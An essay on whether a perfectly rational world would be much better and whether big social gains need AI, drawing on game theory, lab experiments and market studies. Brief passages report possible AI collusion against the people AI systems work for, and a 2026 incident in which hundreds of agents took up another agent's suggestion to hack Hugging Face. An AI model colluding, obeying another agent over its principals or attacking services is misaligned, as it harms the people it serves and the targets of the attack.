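# Would a World of Rational People Be Much Better, and Do Large Social Improvements Need AI?

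## The claim that a rational world would be only somewhat better

Two linked claims appear together in a short argument from October 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that if everybody reasoned perfectly, institutions would get only somewhat better, and science and medicine would move only somewhat faster. The second is that large improvements to the world need advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including research.

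### The exchange on LessWrong

Raemon, a member of the team that runs the forum, posted *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* (2022) on 6 October, according to the archive at LessWrong (2022). Raemon worried that posts about AI were crowding out posts about rationality, and thought this was bad even for work on AI, because "Rationality is for problems we don't know how to solve" and nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe.

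One response was that AI simply is rationality. People can never be properly rational, just as they can never be good calculators, so anyone who wants to know the best action should build a machine to work it out. As the discussion went on, a commenter put the point more sharply. Rationality "doesn't scale". If everyone were rational but AI were impossible, the world would be somewhat better, "But not hugely better." Medicine would still creep along, only a little less slowly. Most countries would resemble the better parts of the EU, because a rational person comparing governments would have to conclude that those work best of the ones we know. (The commenter had been in San Diego the day before, when the blogger Scott Alexander took questions from fans. Astral Codex Ten's *LA and San Diego Meetups This Weekend* had announced that meetup for Sunday 9 October, so the comment probably dates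 from the 10th.)

The step about the EU has a gap. Rational people would copy the best government they knew of, but they would also know that it might not be the best possible. They would presumably try variations, measure the results, and copy whatever worked best. The commenter gave no reason to think such trials would lead to little improvement.

Another user objected that much of the slowness in medicine comes from the FDA and the EMA, the American and European drug regulators, so better reasoning about regulation would speed medicine up. If that's right, the slow step is a human decision, which rationality ought to improve. Econlib's *Make drug approval easier* makes the complaint more fully. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a drug is effective as well as safe, and Econlib estimates that this requirement adds almost a decade to development time. It proposes,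 crediting the economist Dan Klein, that the FDA automatically approve any drug that a counterpart agency has approved in at least one of about 15 fairly wealthy countries. This would require a change in the law, but no AI.

The commenter answered that the rules were "written in blood", because many people had died from badly tested treatments or from treatments that did nothing. This is partly right. Making a drug that plausibly works is much easier than making one that reliably works, and trials are how anyone tells the two apart, so some of Econlib's decade produces real information. But while past deaths are a reason for strict rules, they don't show that the present rules have the right level of strictness, since patients also die waiting for good drugs, and officials get less of the blame for those deaths.

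In the proposal about AI, the commenter assumed that sufficiently advanced AI would make experiments safe. Companies could test drugs on living mock-ups of the human body before giving them to anyone. If a patient reacted badly, an AI could rescue them faster than a doctor could, and with more options. The commenter compared the doctor, who knows a limited number of things to try, to a Go player facing a move they can't answer.

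Safer experiments are a different kind of fix from reforming the FDA. If a regulator loosens testing, drugs come out sooner but harm more people. Better reasoning would help the regulator choose the best point on that trade-off, while safer experiments would improve the trade-off itself, so that drugs could come out just as soon with fewer deaths. I think this is the most interesting idea in the exchange, but building a mock-up body is a biology problem, and the commenter didn't explain why people couldn't eventually solve it without AI.

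### What the two claims mean

Either claim could be true without the other. Rational people without AI might gain little while large improvements came from something else, such as better instruments or more money for research. Then the claim about rationality would be true and the claim about AI false. Or rational people might fix drug approval, taxes and much else, but still be unable to solve some particular problem, such as ageing, without AI. AI could also be necessary but not sufficient. Raemon, for one, didn't treat AI and rationality as rivals, since people need good reasoning to build AI safely.

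Here, a perfectly rational person means someone who believes what the evidence supports and chooses the best way to achieve their own goals. The commenter described rationality as knowing what you don't know and hedging what you do, which covers beliefs but not choices. That narrower definition makes it easier to believe that rationality wouldn't change much.

Even the fuller definition of rationality leaves out knowledge and intelligence. Rational people will still believe something false when the evidence misleads them. Rationality is also separate from intelligence, the ability to come up with a proof or a design. Brilliant people can spend their careers defending a bad idea, even though weighing evidence fairly takes only ordinary intelligence.

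The definition of rationality doesn't include altruism either. *To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism?* distinguishes three things people may mean when they link the two: that rational people choose their good works based more on expected benefit, that they succeed at them more often, and that they want more strongly to help. Only the third would make a selfish person less selfish, and the definition doesn't imply it, so a thief who learned to reason better would still steal, and do it more successfully.

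A world that looked like the better parts of the EU would be an enormous improvement in income, health and honest government for most people alive, though no change for a Dane. So the commenter's forecast is modest only compared with the best countries that exist now. By that standard, a modest gain means that everyone catches up with the best existing practice, and a large gain means going well past it, for example by ending a major disease or multiplying the rate of discovery.

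Progress that is only "slightly less glacial" can make a large difference over a lifetime, because small differences in rates compound. Something that improves by 2% a year is four times as good after seventy years, and at 3% a year it is almost eight times as good.

"Needed" could mean that an improvement is impossible without AI, however long people work at it. A single example of people achieving it without AI refutes that claim. "Needed" could also mean that the improvement would come more slowly without AI, and then it matters how much more slowly and how much harm the delay does. The commenter's complaint about medicine was about speed. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a cure that arrives a century late can't help anyone alive today.

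### Why better reasoning might not improve the result

If everyone on a project team can see the flaw in a plan, the team drops it without anyone having to explain why. This is a convincing reason to expect large gains from rationality in a small group. But a country of millions settles things through votes, prices and laws, and there good reasoning can fail to produce a good collective outcome (a result that many people's choices produce together) in four ways.

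Incentives can reward choices that leave everyone worse off. A fishing crew that spares the last cod leaves them for the next boat, so the cod can vanish even if every crew reasons perfectly. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone, even if all would gain by changing together. Rational crews would see the case for a quota. But an enforced quota is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each crew is tempted to leave the cost of enforcement to the others.

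Institutions sometimes already make up for poor reasoning. A patient who can't read a trial report still gets a drug that passed a trial. Licences, courts and market prices also let people benefit from other people's reasoning. Where these institutions work well, perfecting everyone's reasoning adds less than one would expect.

Rational people may also fail to solve a problem because nobody yet has the necessary knowledge. Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases* points out that no one had seen a virus until the 1930s, and a perfectly rational doctor in 1900 could not have designed a drug to block one. Progress since then has come largely from better tools. The best microscopes now resolve more than ten thousand times as much detail as they did two hundred years ago. Sequencing one person's genome took six months and $50 million in 2003, and now takes under four hours and a few hundred dollars.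 A more rational society might well have paid for those tools sooner, so missing knowledge limits what reasoning can do at a given moment more than what it can do over a century.

Finally, the physical process may be slow. A trial of whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives takes more than ten years. Researchers can measure something in the blood instead, but a treatment may improve the measurement without lengthening anyone's life. Waiting is then the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. If a drug takes twelve years to develop, with four spent thinking and eight spent waiting to see what happens to patients, instantaneous thought would only shorten the process to eight years.

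Advanced AI wouldn't help equally with all of these. It looks most useful for filling gaps in knowledge. According to Works in Progress, AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, helps predict in minutes protein shapes that used to take years to work out. Where biology is slow, an AI would have to wait as long as a person does, unless it could predict the result well enough that nobody had to wait. If every fishing crew had a brilliant AI adviser devoted to that crew's profits, each adviser would still recommend catching the cod.

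### Hassabis and dath ilan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a version of the claim that large social improvements need AI. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he would be "very worried about society today" if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was on its way, and he compared it to the cavalry.

His example was climate change. He doubted that people would get "collective action together quick enough" to make a meaningful difference, and he didn't blame this on bad reasoning. The fishing crews face the same problem, but climate change also has a deadline, so "needed" here means needed in time. He suggests getting around this with new technology, such as fusion or better batteries. This could work even though AI advisers wouldn't save the cod, because cheap clean energy changes the incentives. Once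 it costs less than coal, each country switches out of self-interest and nobody has to enforce an agreement.

Hassabis leads a company that builds AI, which is a reason to discount his optimism a little. The bigger difficulty is that AI is supposed to make up for people's failure to cooperate, but by his own account it will go well only if they cooperate. When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, he named international standards and cooperation on AI, among countries, companies and researchers.

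The best-known expression of the opposite intuition, that a rational world would be much better, is fictional. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, invented a parallel Earth called dath ilan, where schools teach rationality as a standard subject. *Dath Ilan*, by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes a people who coordinate far better than we do. They have one world government, a tax on land but not on income, and electric cars that run in tunnels. *How would you build dath ilan on earth* calls reading about this world melancholy, because humanity "could be so much better off" and economic illiteracy stood in the way.

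A story can't be evidence that such a society would work. It does show what its author expects good reasoning to achieve, but even for that purpose it changes too many things at once, going well beyond teaching everyone to weigh evidence. The average dath ilani has an IQ of 143 by Earth's measure, after generations of subsidies meant to raise it. In *Medianworld*, Lorec and gustaf classify dath ilan as a world whose median person is like Yudkowsky, with the whole spread of personalities shifted to match.

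Dath ilan's technology is no better than Earth's, and perhaps slightly worse, but this only weakly supports the LessWrong commenter, because dath ilan has just a billion people, about an eighth of Earth's population, and has deliberately held some technologies back. Thomas Kwa's *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects the relevant passages, in which the leaders learn that the universe is more dangerous than they had hoped, slow down several major technologies, and move about a fifth of the world's smartest people into a secret project. Yudkowsky's narrator suspects that they could have built faster computer chips and chose not to. This rational society treats advanced AI as a danger to prepare for, rather than something it urgently needs to solve its problems.

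Yudkowsky and the commenter therefore disagree mainly about institutions. The commenter thought rational people would settle on the best governments that already exist, while Yudkowsky imagines them designing much better ones. *Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs* similarly suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, might be enough to start this process in the real world. But someone who likes dath ilan, answering a question about how to build it on Earth, said the easiest way would be to build an AI that shares human aims and ask it for help.

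## Prisoner's dilemma experiments: whether better reasoners cooperate more

The fishing crews that take the last cod are in a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which good reasoning seems to leave everyone worse off. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked for the RAND Corporation on military strategy, usually get the credit for discovering it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners who can each confess or keep quiet, but the game is easier to follow with money. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other has chosen:

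| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3, they get $3 | You get $0, they get $5 |
| You defect | You get $5, they get $0 | You get $1, they get $1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If they defect, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So defecting pays more either way, and two players who both see this get $1 each when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium.

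This can happen even when the players aren't selfish. Two people who each want the money for a different charity face the same choice unless they also care about each other's charity.

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher who wrote a column for *Scientific American*, tried the game on twenty of his friends, as he describes in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). Each friend sent in a single choice, which counted against each of the other nineteen at the payoffs in the table. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He told them to make as much money as they could for themselves and not to consult anyone.

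Fourteen players defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. It's hard to argue that any one defector chose badly. A cooperator who had defected instead would have gained $24, but the other nineteen players would have lost a total of $71.

The defectors had also thought carefully about their choices. Scott Buresh felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown that cooperation does well when the same players meet repeatedly, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

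Hofstadter thought they had all missed an argument for cooperating. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason alone settles whether to cooperate, then ideal reasoners in identical positions must also reach the same answer. Either they all cooperate and get $57 each, or they all defect and get $19 each, so each of them should cooperate. He called people superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. None of the cooperators whose reasons he reports had used this argument. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

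Sidney Nagel, one of the friends, had lost sleep over the problem and gave the standard reply: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does."

Suppose you think there is a probability *q* that the other player will make the same choice as you. Cooperating then earns you 3*q* dollars on average, and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating earns more if *q* is above 5/7, about 71%. Evidential decision theorists accept this calculation because your choice is evidence about what someone like you will do. Causal decision theorists reject it because your choice doesn't cause the other player's, and defecting earns you a dollar or two more whatever the other player has decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed supporters.

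Decision theorists disagree about what perfectly rational people would do, even in this simple game. If the causal theorists are right, everyone in a perfectly rational world defects in a single-round game. If the evidential theorists are right, people cooperate, but only with others who think enough like them. Hofstadter doesn't settle the disagreement because, as Demski points out on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, he never published a full theory of superrationality.

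Even when cooperating is an equilibrium, a little doubt can prevent it. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worth the risk only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others do the same, which means that each of them must be about 89% likely to. Someone who suspects that a few of the others are wavering will waver too, and will realise that everyone else is thinking the same thing. Hofstadter admitted that brighter people would reach this doubt faster. Being rational is therefore not enough for them to cooperate unless they are also confident that everyone else is rational.

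### When players can read each other's reasoning

Unlike Hofstadter's friends, computer programs don't have to guess how alike they are if each can read the other's code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses program equilibria. These are ordinary equilibria in which the players choose programs instead of moves, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

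One such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and a player who instead submits a program that defects loses the other's cooperation. But adding even a harmless comment to one copy makes both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) analysed a more robust program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X itself.

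Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If X is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this implication from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the system proves only true statements. Because FairBot looks at what its opponent will do, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

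This gives an answer to Nagel, because between two FairBots, what one player does affects the other. If one player swapped in a program that defects, the other's FairBot could no longer prove that its opponent would cooperate, so it would defect too. Being able to read each other's code allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Neither player can do better against such a program than by defecting.

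People can't publish their source code, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that we get partial glimpses of one another's intentions from things like tone of voice, and that contracts, treaties and audits are costlier ways to make a promise believable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to programs that are only partly transparent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its approximately 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics. AI systems might one day use this sort of transparency much more fully than people can, but Levine warns that they could also use it to collude against the people they work for.

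### Playing the same person again

An older solution is for the same people to meet again. Suppose that after each round, the same two players play another with probability δ. Let *R* be what each player gets when both cooperate ($3 in the table), *T* what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator ($5), and *P* what each gets when both defect ($1). Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects.

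A player who keeps cooperating expects *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets *T* now but only *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For the payoffs in the table this is 2/4, so cooperation is an equilibrium if there is at least an even chance of another round. The same formula works if δ stands for patience, meaning how much a player values a dollar next round compared with a dollar now.

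If perfectly rational players know exactly when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end, and are certain of each other's rationality, they should defect in every round. In the last round, cooperating can't earn any cooperation later, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-last round either, and so on back to the first. Real people mostly don't defect until near the end. A slight doubt about the other player's rationality can be enough to make cooperating sensible, so ordinary people do better in this game than people who are certain that everyone is perfectly rational.

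If players don't know which round will be the last and are patient enough, the game has many equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a "folk theorem" under which mutual cooperation can happen any fraction of the time in equilibrium, from never to always. Theory alone is therefore not enough to predict which equilibrium better reasoners will reach.

### Sorting players by intelligence

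Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested in the laboratory whether better reasoners cooperate more. Students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each repeated game. In the main sessions, the experimenters put high scorers in one group and low scorers in another without telling the students. Their earlier working paper of the same name describes the design in detail.

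Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. By the formula above, cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.08, and the experimenters set δ at 0.75.

The two groups began by cooperating about equally often. The high scorers' cooperation rate then rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at around 40%. In questionnaires afterwards, the groups didn't differ in how much they said they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. The high scorers seem to have been better at getting what they wanted, rather than kinder.

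Much of the gap arose because low scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points but often lost them far more later. Proto and colleagues count this as an error because it fits none of the strategies they identified among the players. They compare it to goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. The two groups cooperated equally in the stag hunt, a game where abandoning cooperation brings no immediate gain.

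This result supports the idea that better reasoning helps. The test measured intelligence, but giving up a profitable partnership for 2 points is also irrational in the sense used here, because it's a bad way to pursue one's own goal. People who never made that mistake would do better even if they were no more intelligent.

The benefit depended on δ, though. When the experimenters lowered it to 0.5, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but a riskier one. Given the payoffs, a player choosing between always defecting and cooperating for as long as the partner does will do better on average by cooperating at δ = 0.75 if at least 16% of partners would do the same. At δ = 0.5, at least 38% would have to. The high scorers were responding to the incentives, and when the incentive to cooperate was weak, they mostly defected too.

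Mixing the groups helped the low scorers, who cooperated more in mixed sessions than among themselves, and it did not significantly hurt the high scorers. Telling people each other's scores may undo some of this benefit. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that disclosure reduced cooperation because higher scorers trusted a partner less when they knew the partner had scored lower. A world where only some people reason well might therefore lose part of the benefit to distrust.

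### From pairs to countries

Punishing a defector is simple with two players but much harder with a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume on two neighbours who agree to drain a shared meadow. Each knows that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part. With a thousand neighbours, one person's failure to work hardly affects the project, and the rest can't punish him by giving up without leaving their own meadow undrained.

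People can sometimes escape the dilemma by voting. When they vote on a tax to pay for cleaner air, they choose between everyone paying and nobody paying. No one can vote to exempt only themselves, so if cleaner air is worth more to each of them than the tax, they should all vote for it. This weakens the earlier argument about the cod, because crews that would each leave the cost of enforcement to the others could still vote to charge every crew a share. Rational people would presumably hold such votes wherever they could, though each crew might still understate what a quota was worth to it in order to pay less. This solution also requires a government that can collect the money, and most coastal fisheries have one, but there is none for the atmosphere.

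The economist Garett Jones argues in his book *Hive Mind* (2015) that benefits like these help make countries richer. In his view, a country's average cognitive skill raises its prosperity far more than a person's own skill raises their wages. He thinks skilled people make their colleagues more productive, save more, vote for better policies, and find it easier to cooperate. If he is right, comparing the wages of more and less skilled people within one country misses most of the value of skill, because their neighbours share the gains.

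Jones relies on work by Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann, who compared countries' results in international maths and science tests with their economic growth since 1960. Countries with higher scores grew faster, even among countries with similar starting incomes and years of schooling.

But growth could be causing the high scores, since richer countries can afford better schools and food, or good government could be causing both growth and high scores. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to address this by looking at immigrants to the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in high-scoring countries earned more than those schooled in low-scoring ones, while immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools showed no such pattern. This is decent evidence that good schooling raises a person's earnings, but much weaker evidence for Jones's claim, which is about how a person's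 skill benefits everyone else.

Yudkowsky, who imagined the well-coordinated people of dath ilan, is much less complimentary about real rationality enthusiasts. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls an appeal for money he sent to several mailing lists in the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Donations came in straight away, some with warm private notes. But no donor said anything on the lists, where people who weren't giving explained at length why not, so each donor saw only objections and didn't know others were giving too. By contrast, members of the synagogue he attended as a boy called out their pledges from their seats.

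Yudkowsky concludes that people can get stuck in a "valley of partial rationality", where they have learned to criticise but not to agree out loud. He also says that if you do worse with more knowledge, you must be doing something wrong, since you could have acted as though you didn't know it. This is true for one person deciding alone, but it can fail for a group. Two naive players who both cooperate get $3 each. If both learn the argument for defecting, they get $1 each, and neither can fix this by being the only one to go back to cooperating. Yudkowsky would probably reply that the argument for defecting is the mistake. FairBot is partly an attempt to find a replacement for that argument.

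### Language models in public-goods games

Language models let researchers run a version of this experiment directly, because developers often release one model that answers at once and a similar one that reasons at length first. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had such models play a public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each of four players either keeps some money or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. Every dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the player who gave it, but $2 to the group. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single-round trials.

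| Developer and models | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both ways) | 99 | 93 |

Keeping the money is the best selfish choice in a single round, so most of the reasoning models may have solved the problem correctly for a selfish player. That doesn't settle whether they should have been selfish. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break its decision into fifteen steps, its contributions fell from 96% to 33%. In one of these trials, the last step the model wrote for itself was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so it had added a goal while reasoning. Claude's results show that a model can reason at length and still contribute.

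Selfishness is harder to justify when the game is repeated. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points each, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round they had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and could join either a group that allowed members to reward and punish each other or one that didn't. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 averaged 18.7 and GPT-4o 13.7, but the reasoning model o1-mini averaged only 5.4.

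Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although results at the high setting varied a lot. But at the high setting it earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each player would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing and punished nobody. This is probably because it punished more, relative to how much it rewarded, than any other model in the study, and punishment takes tokens from both sides.

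Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current AI. Later work has also given models better tools for cooperating. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that could read their opponents' code, and populations of them settled into approximate program equilibria. Outside the laboratory, AI agents have taken up a shared goal without being told to. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, after another AI agent suggested it.

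## Laboratory markets and herds: when rules matter more than reasoning

How well a group does depends heavily on its members' reasoning in public-goods games, but hardly at all in some markets. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, filled a laboratory market with computer programs that named prices at random, and the programs gained almost as much in total as human traders did.

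### Traders with zero intelligence

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the idea came from a class on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder taught it because many people had blamed such trading for the stock market crash of 1987. The students traded with each other by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and then wanted to compete against a program by their teacher. Sunder and Dan Gode came up with one that was a single line of code.

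The market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices whenever they like, for everyone to see. Each new bid must be higher than the last, and each new asking price lower. When a bid equals or exceeds an asking price, the two traders trade at whichever price came first, and the bidding starts again. Many stock exchanges use a version of these rules.

There were six buyers and six sellers. The experimenters told each buyer privately what each unit was worth to them, and each seller what each unit would cost to supply. A buyer who paid $80 for a unit worth $100 made $20.

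Gode and Sunder's programs picked prices at random, restricted only to a range that prevented losses. A seller could ask for anything from the unit's cost up to $200, and a buyer could bid anything from zero up to the unit's value. The programs didn't remember earlier prices, learn from them or look for a better deal.

Economists judge how well such a market works by its efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a small example. Buyers value five units at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. Total gains are largest if the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers and nobody else trades. Those gains are (10 + 8 + 6) − (1 + 3 + 5) = $15. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $9 seller, the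 $8 buyer with the $7 seller, and so on, each pair gains $1. The total is then $5, so efficiency is only 33%, even though nobody has made a loss.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that business students and random traders both achieved an efficiency close to 99% in Gode and Sunder's experiment. Gode and Sunder were so sure this was a mistake that they spent months looking for bugs. They found many, but none that changed the result. When they let the random traders make losses, efficiency fell to about 90% or less.

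Random bids lead to good matches because of the auction's rules. A buyer who values a unit at $10 bids $5 on average, while one who values it at $2 bids $1, and only the highest bid counts, so the goods usually go to the buyers who value them most. Sunder gives figures for a simplified market in which one buyer and one seller ought to trade and any number of others ought not to. If goods changed hands without prices, efficiency could fall close to zero. Making bids binding and giving priority to the highest one guarantees an average efficiency of at least 75%, and letting sellers name prices as well raises that minimum to 81%.

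Replacing the students with perfectly rational traders could therefore have added only about one percentage point. This is good evidence for the LessWrong commenter's view that perfect reasoning would add little, at least where a good institution already exists. But the traders' task was easy, because they knew exactly what each unit was worth to them and their deals affected nobody else. A double auction for cod could run just as smoothly while overfishing depleted the stock.

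Random traders also explain some of what happens on real exchanges. Ladley describes a model by the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues that treats trading on the London Stock Exchange as a stream of random orders. The model accounts for 96% of the variation in the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. But Farmer and colleagues used the exchange's records to estimate how often orders arrive, so their model includes any effect that traders' reasoning has on those rates.

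### Finding the right price takes a little more

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices moved towards the equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. Later research has cast serious doubt on this finding.

Cliff and Bruten's *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium unless the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images, as they were in the original experiment. As an extreme example, suppose ten sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of $50, and five buyers value a unit at $150, $130, $110, $90 and $70. Sensible sellers would undercut each other until the price was about $50. Random sellers never ask for less than $50 and usually ask for much more, so the average price stays well above $50.

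The result about efficiency holds despite this criticism. In the example, a sale creates the same gain whichever seller makes it. Once all five buyers have bought a unit, the traders have made the full $300 that was possible, and prices only affect how buyers and sellers share it.

Efficiency can also fall well below 99%, to about 80% in Sunder's simplified market when many people who shouldn't trade are bidding, which leaves more room for better reasoning to help. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the original experiment and found that the result depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the auction's rules. This supports the idea that rules matter, but it also means we can't assume every market will be as efficient.

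Even with favourable curves, random traders don't really discover the price. The traders with the most to gain tend to trade first and drop out. This narrows the range of prices the remaining traders can agree on, so the last deals happen near the equilibrium price even if nobody has learned anything. Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, removed this effect by passing each value or cost on to another trader as soon as somebody had used it. Random traders' prices then stayed just as scattered over about 1.5 million trades, while people's prices still settled down. In one market, the standard deviation of people's prices, a measure of scatter, fell from about 9.2 in the first hundred trades to 2.5 in the last 93.

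Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, also object to treating the no-loss rule as part of the market. An auctioneer can check whether buyers have enough money to pay, but not how much the goods are worth to them. Refusing to pay more than something is worth to you takes a little rationality, and efficiency fell by about nine points or more when traders lacked it.

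So "zero intelligence" is a slight exaggeration, but good prices still require little intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat tested programs that learn which bids and asking prices other traders have accepted. The programs' prices had a typical standard deviation of 1.74, compared with 1.70 for people and 8.53 for random traders. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that good prices need more than avoiding losses, but "far less than full strategic rationality".

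People do worse when they have to judge what something will be worth. Ladley describes experiments with an asset that pays a dividend each period, so its value falls as fewer dividends remain. The price often rises well above that value and then crashes. Someone unsure of an asset's value may reasonably look at what others are doing, but this can mislead even a perfect reasoner.

### Herds of perfect reasoners

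Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, asked people to guess, one after another, which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person knew the earlier guesses and the result of their own single draw from the urn, but not what anybody else had drawn. They earned money if they guessed correctly.

Suppose urn A contains two light balls and one dark ball, urn B contains one light ball and two dark ones, and the experimenters are equally likely to use either. People put each ball back after looking at it, so each draw has a two-in-three chance of indicating the correct urn. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, each light ball doubles the odds that the urn is A, and each dark ball halves them.

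If the first person draws a light ball, the odds on A are 2 to 1, so they guess A. If the second person also draws a light ball, the odds are 4 to 1, and they guess A too. If the second person draws a dark ball, the odds are even. We assume that anyone facing even odds follows their own draw, so this person guesses B. Then if the first two people both guess A, everyone can tell that both drew light balls.

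Suppose the third person draws a dark ball. The odds on A are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, so they should guess A despite their own draw. They would also have guessed A with a light ball, so their guess gives the fourth person no new information. The fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade. Everyone rationally copies the people before them, so the group learns nothing more however many people join.

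The herd can also settle on the wrong urn. Two draws are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The rest of the time they disagree, the two guesses cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. Herds form on the right urn four times as often as on the wrong one, so they are wrong one time in five.

Someone guessing alone would be wrong one time in three, so people in the herd benefit from copying. But the group wastes most of its information. If everyone showed their draws and the group went with the majority, it would be wrong much less often:

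| Number of people | Wrong if they pool their draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 21 | 6% |
| 101 | less than 0.1% |

A herd of 101 perfect reasoners would still be wrong about 20% of the time. In Anderson and Holt's laboratory experiments, herds formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow.

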